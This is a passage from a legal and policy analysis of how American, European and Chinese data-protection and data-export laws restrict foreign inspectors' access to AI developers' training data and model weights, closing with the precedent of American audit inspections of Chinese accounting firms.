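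"Access" includes the ability to read data, so an inspector can have access without downloading anything. If a developer gives a Chinese inspector 5,000 written conversations about health and nothing else that year, it stays below the threshold. If the inspector can search the whole archive, all of it probably counts toward the threshold, even if he opens only a few conversations.

### Whether an inspection is a covered transaction

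Most of a web-scraped corpus falls outside the rule, which excludes data "lawfully available to the public" in government records or widely distributed media, such as open-access websites. The exclusion would not cover a stolen customer database posted online, because it is not lawfully available. Developers can turn public data into covered data by processing it. In one of DOJ's examples, a company extracts face scans from public social media photos, and the scans count as biometric identifiers even though the photos are public.

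Whether the rule covers user conversations depends on what they contain, since it has no separate category for them. The rule excludes a name linked only to an email address as ordinary contact data, but if the developer also stores the user's IP address with them, the combination is a covered identifier. A message about the user's symptoms is health data, and a chatbot with millions of American users would easily pass the threshold of 10,000 people. The developer might invoke the rule's exclusion for "personal communications", but this seems meant for people's own letters and calls, and it probably doesn't cover a company that hands over an archive of its users' messages.

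Even bulk health data fall under the rule only if access comes through data brokerage or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to them, or "similar commercial transactions". Corporate Compliance Insights infers from DOJ's examples that someone must receive money or another valuable benefit. In the DOJ example most helpful to inspectors, an American scientist shares bulk genetic data with a co-author in a country of concern. This is not data brokerage because neither pays the other. In the next example, a university in such a country funds the study and gets the data in return, which counts as data brokerage.

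The rule therefore probably does not cover an inspector who gives nothing in return, even if he is a Chinese official. This is surprising, because the rule is meant to keep such data from the Chinese government, and a developer would be unwise to rely too heavily on this reading. DOJ's examples cannot change what the regulation's text means, and many inspections involve some exchange. If China let the developer sell its product there in return for an inspection, DOJ could call that a commercial transaction.

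If the developer pays a Chinese evaluator, their contract is a vendor agreement, which the rule allows only under security requirements. Anderson and colleagues explain that these requirements are designed to keep covered persons from accessing the data. Blocking that access would defeat the purpose of an inspection. For bulk genetic data, the rule prohibits the contract altogether.

The rule is much less strict about foreigners who are not covered persons. A developer can sell or license bulk data to a Japanese company as long as the company promises not to sell or license the data on to a country of concern or a covered person. The developer must report any suspected breach of that promise within 14 days.

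Civil penalties can reach the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violators risk up to 20 years in prison. DOJ had published no enforcement action by late 2025, according to LexBlog. Private plaintiffs have already sued, arguing that a company loses consent as a defence if it intercepts its users' communications to send data illegally to China. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let one such case proceed. Users could try the same argument against a developer that shared their chats.

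### Official business and international agreements

The rule exempts transactions for the official business of the US government, including those under a grant, contract or other agreement with it. A developer could presumably rely on this if CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, arranged a joint inspection with foreign partners, but its agreement with the government would have to cover the foreign partners' access. In DOJ's example, a federal grant that pays only for a research institution's equipment does not exempt the institution's contract to share genetic data with a foreign laboratory.

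A separate exemption covers transactions that an international agreement requires or authorises, if the United States is a party to it. DOJ lists 15 examples, including the World Health Organization's constitution and agreements with China on customs and science. The list is not exhaustive, so a new AI agreement could qualify without a change to the rule if it provided for access to training data. A joint statement of principles would probably not be enough. DOJ can also license individual transactions or classes of transactions.

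### The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act

Congress passed a separate law, the *Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024*, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Under the House-passed text (U.S. Congress, 2024), a data broker may not make sensitive data about an individual in the United States available to a foreign adversary country or an entity it controls. Those countries are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to a warning letter to data brokers (FTC, 2026).

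In some ways the Act is stricter than the DOJ rule. It has no minimum quantity, so it can apply to a single person's record, and it expressly lists private communications as sensitive. It also has no exemption for international agreements. Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA)* recommends that Congress add a knowledge requirement, because a company can currently break the law without knowing it.

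But the Act applies only to data brokers, which are companies that receive "valuable consideration" for passing on data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. A developer is not a data broker for its chat logs, because it collects them from its own users. It could be one for medical records it licensed from a hospital, if it received something valuable for showing them. The Act also excludes companies to the extent that their product is something other than sensitive data or access to it. This exclusion helps a developer that sells a chatbot, but the argument is weaker when an inspector comes specifically to read the data.

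### How the GDPR restricts transfers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable living person. It has no general exclusion for public information, so a web page that names someone contains personal data. It applies to companies established in the EU and to foreign companies that offer services to people there. Truly anonymous data are exempt, but chats are very hard to anonymise because people mention their employers, families and home towns.

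Article 44 of the GDPR allows a company to transfer personal data to a country outside the EU, or to an international organisation, only on the grounds set out in the articles that follow it. The company also needs a legal basis for disclosing the data at all, and the conditions for health data are stricter.

Letting someone abroad view data remotely can count as a transfer under EU law. Under 2023 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a company makes a transfer when it sends data or makes them available to a separate organisation outside the EU. A company therefore makes a transfer if it lets an official at an institute in Tokyo read a file on its Paris server. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. TikTok appealed. The law is less clear if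 the official travels to Paris and reads the file there, because the data stay in France but the institute learns what they contain.

The easiest legal ground for sending personal data abroad is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Britain has one, which should cover AISI. The 2019 decision on Japan covers private businesses but not government bodies. The decision on the United States covers only companies that join a special framework, and government institutes and most non-profits cannot join. China has no adequacy decision.

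Without an adequacy decision, a company usually relies on Article 46 and signs the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The recipient promises to protect the data, and the people whose data is sent can enforce many of those promises in court. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, the company must also check whether the recipient's government could override those promises. If it could, the company has to stop the transfer or add protection such as encryption, which helps little if the inspector has to read the data.

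Article 49 adds narrow derogations. A person can explicitly consent to a transfer after being told of the risks, but a developer could hardly ask everyone whose data is in a training corpus. A company may sometimes rely on its own compelling interests, but only for a one-off transfer that concerns a limited number of people. Another derogation allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but only if EU law or a member state's law recognises the interest. Foreign officials therefore cannot rely on their own government's view that AI inspections are important. An inspection treaty that the EU had joined would be good evidence that EU law recognises the interest.

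### Foreign orders and international organisations

Under Article 48, a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, a company can still comply if another ground permits the transfer, but the order itself is not a ground. A French developer, for example, could not justify sending chat logs to Washington by citing an American order alone. Article 48 does not affect the EU's own power to demand access to models.

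The GDPR's transfer rules would apply to data given to an international inspectorate even if it were based in The Hague, because the rules cover international organisations wherever those are based. In 2025 the European Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for such a body, the European Patent Organisation, which has its headquarters in Munich. A new inspectorate could seek one too. Standard contractual clauses would suit it less well, because they depend on people being able to sue, and international organisations often have immunity from lawsuits.

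### Models that reveal their training data

These laws can also restrict access to a model. In one of DOJ's examples, the American subsidiary of a company in a country of concern sells worldwide subscriptions to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. This is prohibited data brokerage because the subsidiary knows or should know that its parent can extract the data. The European Data Protection Board similarly said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract the data. A developer might therefore need a legal ground under the GDPR to send weights abroad, even if export law allowed it.

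### One corpus and two inspectors

Suppose an international team wants to examine two datasets, one about Americans held by a Californian developer and one about Europeans held by a French developer. Both contain public web text, medical records licensed from hospitals, and chat logs. The team works remotely, pays nothing, and is not acting under a treaty. Its Japanese member works for a government institute in Tokyo, and its Chinese member works for a ministry in Beijing.

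Both American measures allow the Californian developer to show the Japanese inspector all three parts, though medical privacy law or the hospitals' contracts may still protect the records. The developer should forbid the inspector to share the data with his Chinese colleague, because deliberately using the inspector as a go-between could count as evasion.

The developer may show the Chinese inspector the public web text. The 2024 Act doesn't stop the developer from showing him the chat logs, and the DOJ rule probably doesn't either if the developer gets nothing in return. The medical records are riskier, because both measures could apply if the developer does get something in return. Removing names might take the records outside the 2024 Act, which covers only data reasonably linkable to a person, but they would still fall under the DOJ rule. A cautious developer would ask DOJ for a licence.

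In France, the developer needs a legal ground for transferring any part of the training set that contains personal data, including the web text. A private Japanese evaluator could rely on the EU's adequacy decision for Japan, but the decision does not cover the institute, so the developer would probably use standard contractual clauses. The required assessment of Japanese law is easier because the Commission has already examined that law. The medical records also need an exception from the GDPR's general ban on processing health data.

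The French developer very probably cannot show any of the personal data to the Chinese inspector. Standard clauses are meant partly to protect data from the recipient's government, and here the recipient is that government. None of the derogations fits. The restriction covers even the developer's copy of public web text, although the inspector could download many of the same pages himself if the developer gave him a list of addresses.

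A treaty requiring this access would change the result in both the United States and Europe. In the United States, the DOJ rule's exemption would apply immediately, but Congress might have to amend the 2024 Act. In Europe, the treaty could set out how inspectors must protect the data, which would be a sounder basis for repeated inspections than a derogation meant for exceptional cases. China has its own conditions for the same kinds of data, so a treaty would also have to address them before inspectors could examine a Chinese developer's training data.

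## China's classes of data and the conditions for taking them abroad

A Chinese developer may send most kinds of data abroad without seeking permission. Chinese law sets conditions mainly for personal information and for data that the state considers important, so the developer has to know which class each part of a training set belongs to before a foreign inspector sees it. The developer can usually recognise personal information itself, but to identify important data it depends on lists that government departments are still writing.

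### Three overlapping laws

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, contains the strictest rule, which binds few companies. Under Article 39, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), operators of "critical information infrastructure" must store personal information and important data in China. They may send such data abroad only if their business truly requires it, and normally only after a government security assessment. Officials decide which companies count as such operators, in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026).

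The Data Security Law (DSL) and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), both from 2021, apply to other companies too. The DSL covers all data and requires any company to meet official conditions before it exports important data. The PIPL protects information about people, much as the GDPR does in Europe. But the GDPR often lets a company use personal data on the basis of its own "legitimate interests", and the PIPL does not, so Chinese companies depend more on consent.

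Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the Cybersecurity Law's fines and added an article on AI. The article provides for state support in building "training data resources" but does not assign training data to any class. Under all these rules, "abroad" means outside the mainland, so sending a file to a server in Hong Kong counts as an export.

### Five classes of data

Lawyers use the following definitions. The first three come from the Beijing Lawyers Association's *Guidelines for Lawyers Handling Outbound Data Transfers* (2024), and the fourth comes from the DSL, in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

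- Personal information is any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, unless someone has anonymised it.
- Sensitive personal information is information that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if it leaked. It includes health, biometric, financial and location data, religious belief, and everything about children under 14.
- Important data could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone leaked, altered or misused them.
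- Core data concern national security, "the lifelines of the national economy", or major public interests. The DSL calls for stricter management of them but does not describe it.
- State secrets are matters that officials have classified under a separate secrecy law.

Before China introduced its rules on important data, companies could largely share their Chinese data with partners abroad as long as the data were not state secrets, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Important Data Regime Challenges Global Norms*.

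The classes overlap. Medical records are sensitive personal information, and a large enough collection of them can also be important data, in which case the stricter rules apply. A company that handles personal information about more than 10 million people must meet some of the duties of a company with important data, even if no one has classed its data as important.

### Who decides what is important

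Under the Data Security Law (DSL), a national body coordinates catalogues of important data, and each region and government department lists the important data in its region or field. Companies must also identify and declare important data themselves. For some time, it was unclear what a company had to do if no one had told it that its data were important.

In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of data exports, added to the uncertainty over who must identify important data. Article 2 of its *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* requires companies to identify and declare important data, but then exempts them from a security assessment for data that no authority has announced as important. In *Moving Data, Moving Target*, Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024) found that this could mean either that a company had to come forward on its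 own or that it could wait for the government to contact it.

The CAC mostly settled the matter in May 2025, as Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China's Data Security* explains. It will not penalise a company for failing to identify important data if the company's field has no published standard or filing rules and no authority has notified it. Once an authority notifies the company or publishes the classification, the company has two months to apply for an assessment if it needs to keep exporting the data.

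This promise may not help AI developers much, because it applies only where no standard exists. Industrial guidelines in force since April 2025 cover 20 sectors, including software and IT services. They class as important any data that bear on "AI security", source code for export-controlled industrial products, and unclassified material used to produce state secrets. A developer that counts as a software company probably has to check its data against these criteria.

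### The three routes out

The Provisions of March 2024 set the present thresholds. Companies count the people whose information they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No approval |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
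| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data in any amount | Security assessment |

The last line is in the Chinese text of the Provisions, which the bank SMBC reproduces. Operators of critical infrastructure generally need an assessment to export any amount of personal information. The count toward each threshold covers everything a company sends to all its foreign recipients, whereas the US Justice Department's data rule counts dealings between the same two parties. A developer that already exports customer data might therefore reach a threshold by sending an inspector a small sample.

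Before applying to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for a security assessment, the company must assess the risks itself. It then applies through the CAC's provincial office. Under the CAC's *Measures for Security Assessment of Outbound Data Transfers* (2022), the company's own assessment must consider whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data are, and whether the recipient can protect them. The official template, *Risk Self-Assessment Report for Outbound Data Transfers*, also requires the company to state who controls it, which data centres will hold the data and whether the recipient will pass them on.

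The CAC then has 45 working days after accepting the application to decide, or longer in complicated cases. Those 45 days are more than twice the 20 business days that Europe's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. But an approval lasts three years, so a developer could apply once for a series of similar inspections by the same institute.

By December 2024 the CAC had completed 285 assessments and rejected 27, according to Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*. Most of the rejected companies had not obtained proper consent from the people concerned. In a few cases the CAC saw a security risk or doubted that the company needed to export important data. These figures suggest that a well-prepared application usually succeeds, though they leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

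Under the second route, the company and the foreign recipient sign a standard contract and file it with the provincial office. The recipient accepts Chinese law and agrees to answer the Chinese regulator's questions. A private evaluator might accept these terms, but a foreign government's institute probably would not. The third route is certification by an approved body, under rules that took effect in January 2026.

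Some transfers of personal information need none of these procedures. A company may send abroad the information it needs to perform a contract with the person concerned (such as a hotel booking), manage its employees across borders, or respond to an emergency. It may also send back personal information that it collected abroad and processed in China, if it added no personal information or important data from China. A Chinese developer could therefore show a foreign inspector its Brazilian users' chats without approval if it had kept them separate from its Chinese users' chats.

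These exemptions do not cover important data, and they remove only the procedure. A company using one still has to inform people and, where it relies on consent, obtain separate consent to the transfer. In 2025 the police penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' information to France without using any of the three routes, giving adequate notice or obtaining separate consent.

### Free trade zones

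Each free trade zone may draw up its own "negative list" of data that still need one of the three procedures. Companies in the zone can export all other data without going through any of these procedures. In April 2025 the CAC said that a list adopted in one zone also applies in the others, according to the trade consultant Nigel Cory's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026). By June 2025 such lists covered 17 sectors.

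The section on AI training data in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Data Export Negative List* (2025 version) requires a security assessment only for audio or images containing sensitive information about at least 50,000 people, or text containing such information about at least 100,000. These thresholds apply to exports for model training, algorithm development or "product testing". The list does not define "product testing", but a safety inspection could reasonably count. If an inspection does not count, the usual threshold of 10,000 people applies.

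### Reading data from abroad and inside China

Viewing a file from abroad counts as an export even if the file stays in China. In its *Answers to Reporters' Questions* on the 2022 Measures, the CAC said the rules cover data stored in China that organisations or individuals abroad "can" access or retrieve. The official *Guide to Filing Standard Contracts for Outbound Transfers of Personal Information* also covers information that those organisations or individuals can query, download or export.

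Because the CAC's wording includes "can", potential access to data seems to be enough to count as an export, whereas BIS does not treat potential access to technology as a release. A developer that gives an evaluator in Singapore a login to search its Shanghai server has probably exported everything she can search, even if she opens only a few files. A 2025 draft on car data, the Ministry of Transport's *Guidelines on the Security of Outbound Automotive Data*, leaves out "can" and refers to organisations or individuals who query or retrieve the data. That wording would favour counting only what she reads, but it applies only to the car industry.

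If the evaluator flies to Shanghai and reads the files there, the wording is harder to apply. She is no longer an individual abroad, and Chinese data law has no general equivalent of the American deemed export. But her employer is still an organisation abroad, and it will learn what she reports. Sending home notes that contain users' names is plainly a transfer, but if she sends only a conclusion, such as the share of chats that mention weapons, she has probably exported neither personal information nor important data.

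No published rule appears to settle whether the reading itself is an export. A cautious developer would treat a visit by a foreign institute's staff as an export. It could treat a visit by a foreign evaluator's Chinese subsidiary as domestic as long as the subsidiary sent nothing abroad and the parent company had no remote access to the files. Even within China, a company must assess the risks and set out the recipient's duties, usually in a contract, before it gives important data to another organisation. It must also keep records for at least three years.

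### Whether weights are data

The DSL defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". Model weights easily fit this definition, because a weights file is an electronic record of information learned in training.

Weights covered by China's export controls on AI technology can still fall under the DSL, because a file can be both technology and data, and the DSL itself provides for export controls on some data. However, weights might belong only under the export controls, because Chinese rules often treat algorithms separately from data. The Cybersecurity Law lists "algorithms" and "training data resources" separately, and the Beijing list defines AI training data as the inputs to a model.

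Ordinary data can leave China freely, so classifying weights as data has little effect by itself. What matters most to a developer is whether weights are important data, and the Beijing list is the closest thing to an official answer. For self-driving cars, the list includes "algorithm parameters" among the important data that relate to China's technological strength and competitiveness. For AI generally, it includes algorithm source code and "base model data" among the high-value, sensitive data that affect the industry's competitiveness.

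"Base model data" could mean the weights of a large general-purpose model or the data used to build one. The list's definition of training data favours the second meaning. But the list also covers source code, which is not a training input, so a developer could not safely assume that the list excludes its weights.

Many Chinese companies publish model weights for anyone in the world to download, and Cory describes open models as part of China's industrial strategy. This suggests that ordinary weights are not important data, since each release would otherwise have required a security assessment. Regulators might still classify the weights of a stronger model as important data if its developer keeps them private.

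### Whether a model inherits the class of its training data

A model might also be important data because of what it learned from its training data. Whether data are important depends on the harm that a leak could cause. If a developer trains a model on important data about the electricity grid, and someone can extract that data from the weights, leaking the weights would do much the same harm as leaking the original files. Some entries in the Beijing list expressly cover derived material, including the results of analysing large medical databases and data derived from certain customs declarations.

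Those entries also support the opposite conclusion, because the city's officials explicitly included derived data where they wanted to cover it, and the AI section has no such wording for models trained on important data. A rule that counted any trace of important data would also be too broad, as with controlled technical data under the ITAR, because a single training document could change how a general chatbot is classified.

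It makes more sense to ask what someone could recover from the model, as European regulators do with personal data. By that test, a model would be important data if it can reproduce grid records, but not if it only learned some engineering from them. But no Chinese authority appears to have adopted this test, or to have decided on other grounds whether the weights of a general-purpose model are important data. A developer that wants to send such weights to an inspector would be wise to ask the CAC and its industry regulator first.

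### One corpus in Beijing

Suppose a developer in Beijing has trained a model on public web text, the chats of one million Chinese users, and an industrial dataset that a ministry gave it to process. The developer does not operate critical infrastructure. Three inspectors want to see the training data: a private evaluator working remotely from Singapore, an official at AISI in London, and a Chinese evaluator with no foreign owner.

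The web text is probably not important data, which *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes as regulated and non-public. Any part without personal information can go to all three inspectors. But web pages name people, and the definition of personal information has no exception for public facts. A large corpus could easily name a million people, and the thresholds, read literally, would then require a security assessment for pages that anyone can read online. The developer could avoid the assessment by removing names or by giving the foreign inspectors a list of web addresses instead of the text.

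The chats are harder to take abroad. If the Singapore evaluator can search all of them, the developer needs a security assessment because it has reached the threshold of one million people. It would need one anyway, since far more than 10,000 users have presumably mentioned their health or finances. A sample from 5,000 users would need only a standard contract or certification if the developer had exported little else that year. Under Beijing's rules, the standard contract might cover a sample from nearly 100,000 users if the inspection counts as product testing. But the filing guide forbids dividing the full archive into small batches to avoid an assessment.

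The developer also needs a legal basis for showing the chats. Users who agreed to let their chats improve the product have not agreed to let a foreign evaluator read them, so the developer would probably need separate consent from each user. It must also show that the transfer is necessary, a requirement the CAC has interpreted narrowly. In October 2025 the CAC said that a hotel chain did not need to send Chinese domestic travellers' bookings through its central reservation system abroad. The CAC might also ask why the evaluator could not work from statistics or from searches run in China.

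For AISI, a security assessment is more realistic than a standard contract, even for a small sample. China also bans giving data to foreign authorities without approval, which might be a separate obstacle. The Chinese evaluator can read the chats without an export procedure, though the developer still needs a legal basis for sharing them. The evaluator could then send the foreign inspectors findings that contain no personal information or important data.

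The developer first needs the ministry's consent to show the industrial dataset to anyone else, even the Chinese evaluator, because the DSL forbids a company that processes government data for an authority to give the data to others without authorisation. The ministry should also know whether it has classed the dataset as important data. If the dataset is important data, the developer needs a security assessment before showing any of it to the evaluator in Singapore or to AISI, even if the records are anonymised.

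If the dataset contains core data, the developer should expect a refusal. Violating the rules on core data can lead to a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) and criminal charges. If the dataset contains state secrets, none of the three transfer routes applies, and the developer would need permission under the secrecy law. If the ministry consents and confirms that the dataset contains no personal information and no data from the restricted classes, all three inspectors may see it, subject to export control law.

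### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

Cory argues that Beijing designed the system to give officials as much discretion as possible. He told the commission, which advises Congress on China, that companies face growing duties and no independent court can restrain the state. Officials can class commercial data as important after the fact, which removes any exemption the company was relying on. The rules do not specify who decides whether a transfer is "necessary". Cory expects the classification of AI training and model data to become a more important policy tool, and thinks China could use it against foreign companies.

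The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave different reasons in 2022. It said that more data were crossing borders and that countries protected them to different standards, which created risks for individuals and national security. It added that many other countries were developing similar controls. Sacks and colleagues report that when the CAC relaxed its rules in 2024, the law professor Hong Yanqing described the change as an effort to "rebalance" economic and security aims. Another professor, Wang Xixin, thought it also responded to the foreign perception that China overemphasises data localization.

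The CAC has since raised the thresholds, approved about nine in ten of the applications it assessed, and promised not to punish companies for failing to guess that their data were important. This record doesn't suggest that it keeps the rules vague in order to trap companies. Cory himself points out that the United States now treats large transfers of personal data as a security matter. His argument about discretion is stronger, because the CAC can change its interpretation of the rules by publishing another set of answers, and a company that disagrees has no independent court to turn to.

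This discretion could make an inspection agreement easier to carry out, because if Beijing wanted to admit foreign inspectors, the CAC could approve their access to most training data without new legislation. But inspectors could not count on keeping that access, because an authority could later class a dataset as important and the CAC could then refuse approval in its assessment.

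## China's ban on giving data to foreign authorities without approval

Article 36 of the Data Security Law (DSL) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. A Chinese developer with every permission it needs to send a dataset abroad may still break the law by showing it to a foreign official. Whether the ban covers foreign inspectors depends largely on whether they count as a "law enforcement body", and no published Chinese rule appears to define the phrase.

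### What the ban covers

Article 36 applies to data of every kind, as the law firm Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* points out, so it covers a developer's weights even if they are not important data. It also covers information about foreigners if that information is stored in China. A developer that used the exemption to send its Brazilian users' chats abroad would still need approval to give them to a Brazilian prosecutor. Article 41 of the PIPL, which Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information* reproduces, contains almost the same ban for personal information.

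Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, conclude that Article 36 does not cover data that a company generates in China but stores directly abroad. If a Chinese company first sends a file to a foreign affiliate and expects a foreign authority to be involved, they think the company still needs approval before the authority gets the file. If the affiliate itself hands over the data, the Chinese company's liability may depend on whether it controlled the data, knew about the disclosure and agreed to it.

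A copy of a Chinese model on a server in Frankfurt is a harder case, because the developer sent it from China. A copy that the developer put there years ago to serve European customers is difficult to describe as data stored in China. But if the developer moved it there the week after a European regulator asked to see the model, Chinese officials could reasonably treat the move as part of the disclosure.

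A company that breaks the ban risks a warning and a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, according to the official English version of the DSL. If the consequences are serious, the fine is 1 million to 5 million yuan (up to about $750,000), and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the managers responsible up to 500,000 yuan each. For serious violations involving personal information, the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

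The law requires approval from "competent authorities" but sets them no deadline and gives little detail on how to get it. In 2026 the government had still not named the approving body, though Yin and colleagues expect the industry regulator, the Ministry of Justice or the CAC to take part.

Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle a foreign request under Chinese law and any treaty China has joined, or else under the principle of "equality and reciprocity". Jones Day infers that they will consider how the other country has treated China's own requests. A British request to examine a Chinese model might therefore depend partly on whether Chinese officials could examine a British one.

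### How the ban grew from draft to draft

The legislature published two drafts before it passed the law, and the ban became stricter with each version. DigiChina's *Translation* of the 2020 draft shows the mildest version, and the law firm WilmerHale's *China's Draft Data Security Law Would Penalize Unauthorized Data Export* (2021) describes the second draft.

| | First draft (2020) | Second draft (April 2021) | Final law (June 2021) |
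|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bodies covered | Law enforcement | Judicial and law enforcement | Judicial and law enforcement |
| Applies only if the foreign body needs or requests the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| If a treaty covers the request | Follow the treaty | The treaty may be followed | Approval apparently still needed |
| Maximum fine for a company | None | 1 million yuan | 5 million yuan |

The most important change for AI testing is in the second row. Both drafts applied only when a foreign authority sought the data, so a company that volunteered data might have escaped the ban. The final law dropped that condition. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the law also covers companies that report their own wrongdoing to American prosecutors, and perhaps even those that file financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most foreign testing of AI models is voluntary,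 but under the final text a Chinese developer cannot rely on that to avoid the ban.

The International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 had already imposed a narrower ban. It forbids anyone in China to give foreign countries evidence or assistance for criminal proceedings without the government's consent. It does not cover civil lawsuits or ordinary regulation, so it would rarely affect a safety test. Many lawyers doubted that the ban would be enforced because the law contains no penalties for breaking it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the authorities relied on companies to ask for consent. The DSL extended the ban to civil and administrative matters and added fines.

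### The broad and narrow readings

On the broad reading, Article 36 covers nearly any foreign government body. Zhou and colleagues think its literal words could include all American courts and any executive agency. The legislature removed the request condition, evidently because it wanted to control what reaches foreign authorities even when no investigation is under way, and this supports the broad reading. Jones Day reports that in July 2021, before the DSL was in force, Chinese regulators opened an investigation into a large Chinese technology company, partly over data it had given to foreign authorities.

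On the narrow reading, the ban covers only bodies that enforce the law, and perhaps only when they are enforcing it. Yin and colleagues describe it as a ban on giving data to foreign governments or courts "in connection with law enforcement or judicial proceedings". The wording of the 2018 law also supports this reading. That law bans giving evidence to "foreign countries", so the legislature could have written "foreign governments" in the DSL if it had meant to cover all of them.

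The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, since "law enforcement" would mean very little if it included every government laboratory and statistics office. But a developer has to predict how Chinese officials will interpret the law, and they have good reason to prefer the broad reading, which gives them more control. Four kinds of inspector show where the difference matters.

**The EU's AI Office**, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand information and propose fines. It is very probably a law enforcement body on either reading. In May 2026, China told companies not to cooperate with a Commission investigation into subsidies, citing its rules against giving data to foreign authorities without approval, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). The Commission was acting as an economic regulator in that case, so "law enforcement"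 evidently covers more than police and prosecutors.

AISI, the British institute, cannot fine a developer, compel it to disclose anything or take a model off the market, so on the narrow reading a Chinese developer could show AISI its weights without approval under Article 36. The risk is that AISI belongs to a government department and may share what it learns with agencies that do enforce the law. A promise from AISI not to share the data with them would strengthen the developer's position but would not bind the Chinese authorities. Without official guidance, a developer would be unwise to send AISI anything valuable before asking those authorities.

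**A treaty inspectorate.** The official English version of Article 36 refers to any "overseas" judicial or law enforcement body, while DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) refers to those "of foreign countries". DigiChina's wording might leave out an international inspectorate, which would not belong to any one country. But the EU is not a country either, and China still objects when the Commission collects data. An inspectorate that could declare a state in breach of an agreement might also count as a law enforcement body, since it would be enforcing rules of a kind.

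If China had joined the treaty, its authorities would have to follow it when handling the inspectorate's requests, but the developer would apparently still need the authorities' approval. Conventus Law (2021) interprets the law's final text this way, although both drafts had let companies rely on a treaty's own provisions. The treaty would make a refusal hard to justify, but approval might not come before the inspector arrived.

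**A private evaluator working for a regulator.** The AI Office may use outside experts to evaluate models (AI Tech Connect, *What activates on 2 August 2026*). A private company is not a law enforcement body, and Jones Day considered it unclear whether Article 36 covers giving data to a private party under a foreign court order. But if the developer knows the evaluator will pass the data to the regulator, Chinese officials could fairly say that the developer has provided the data to the regulator indirectly. The developer would have a better argument if the evaluator worked in China and reported only its conclusions.

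Even on the broad reading, the ban probably does not cover transfers to an evaluator that the developer hires for its own purposes. Chinese officials may still investigate such a transfer. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that a Chinese regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic, a private company.

### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audit papers

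The closest precedent comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the working papers in which auditors record their evidence. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities denied the PCAOB full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

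The audit firms faced a conflict similar to the one AI developers may face. In 2012 the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding audit papers. The firms said Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. In 2015 each paid $500,000 to settle, but the PCAOB still could not inspect them properly.

Congress then put pressure on the companies that the firms audited. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, the PCAOB must determine each year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. The SEC explains that companies using the affected firms must first make extra disclosures. If the problem lasts, the SEC must ban trading in their shares, originally after three consecutive years. Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable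 for audit investigations* reports that the PCAOB made such determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and Finance Ministry. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the protocol allowed access to the papers and staff of any firm the board chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions" (Brasseur, 2022, *A step in the process*). Inspectors could also take testimony directly from the firms' employees.

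The PCAOB tested the promise immediately. It chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and TMTPost reports that it did so without consulting the Chinese government. According to CFO Dive, more than 30 PCAOB staff worked on site in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its 2021 determinations. According to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*, this removed the immediate threat to hundreds of listed Chinese companies.

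The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, including all four at KPMG Huazhen. The PCAOB published these first reports on 10 May 2023. That November, it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. These results are good evidence that the access was real, since a staged inspection would be very unlikely to produce them.

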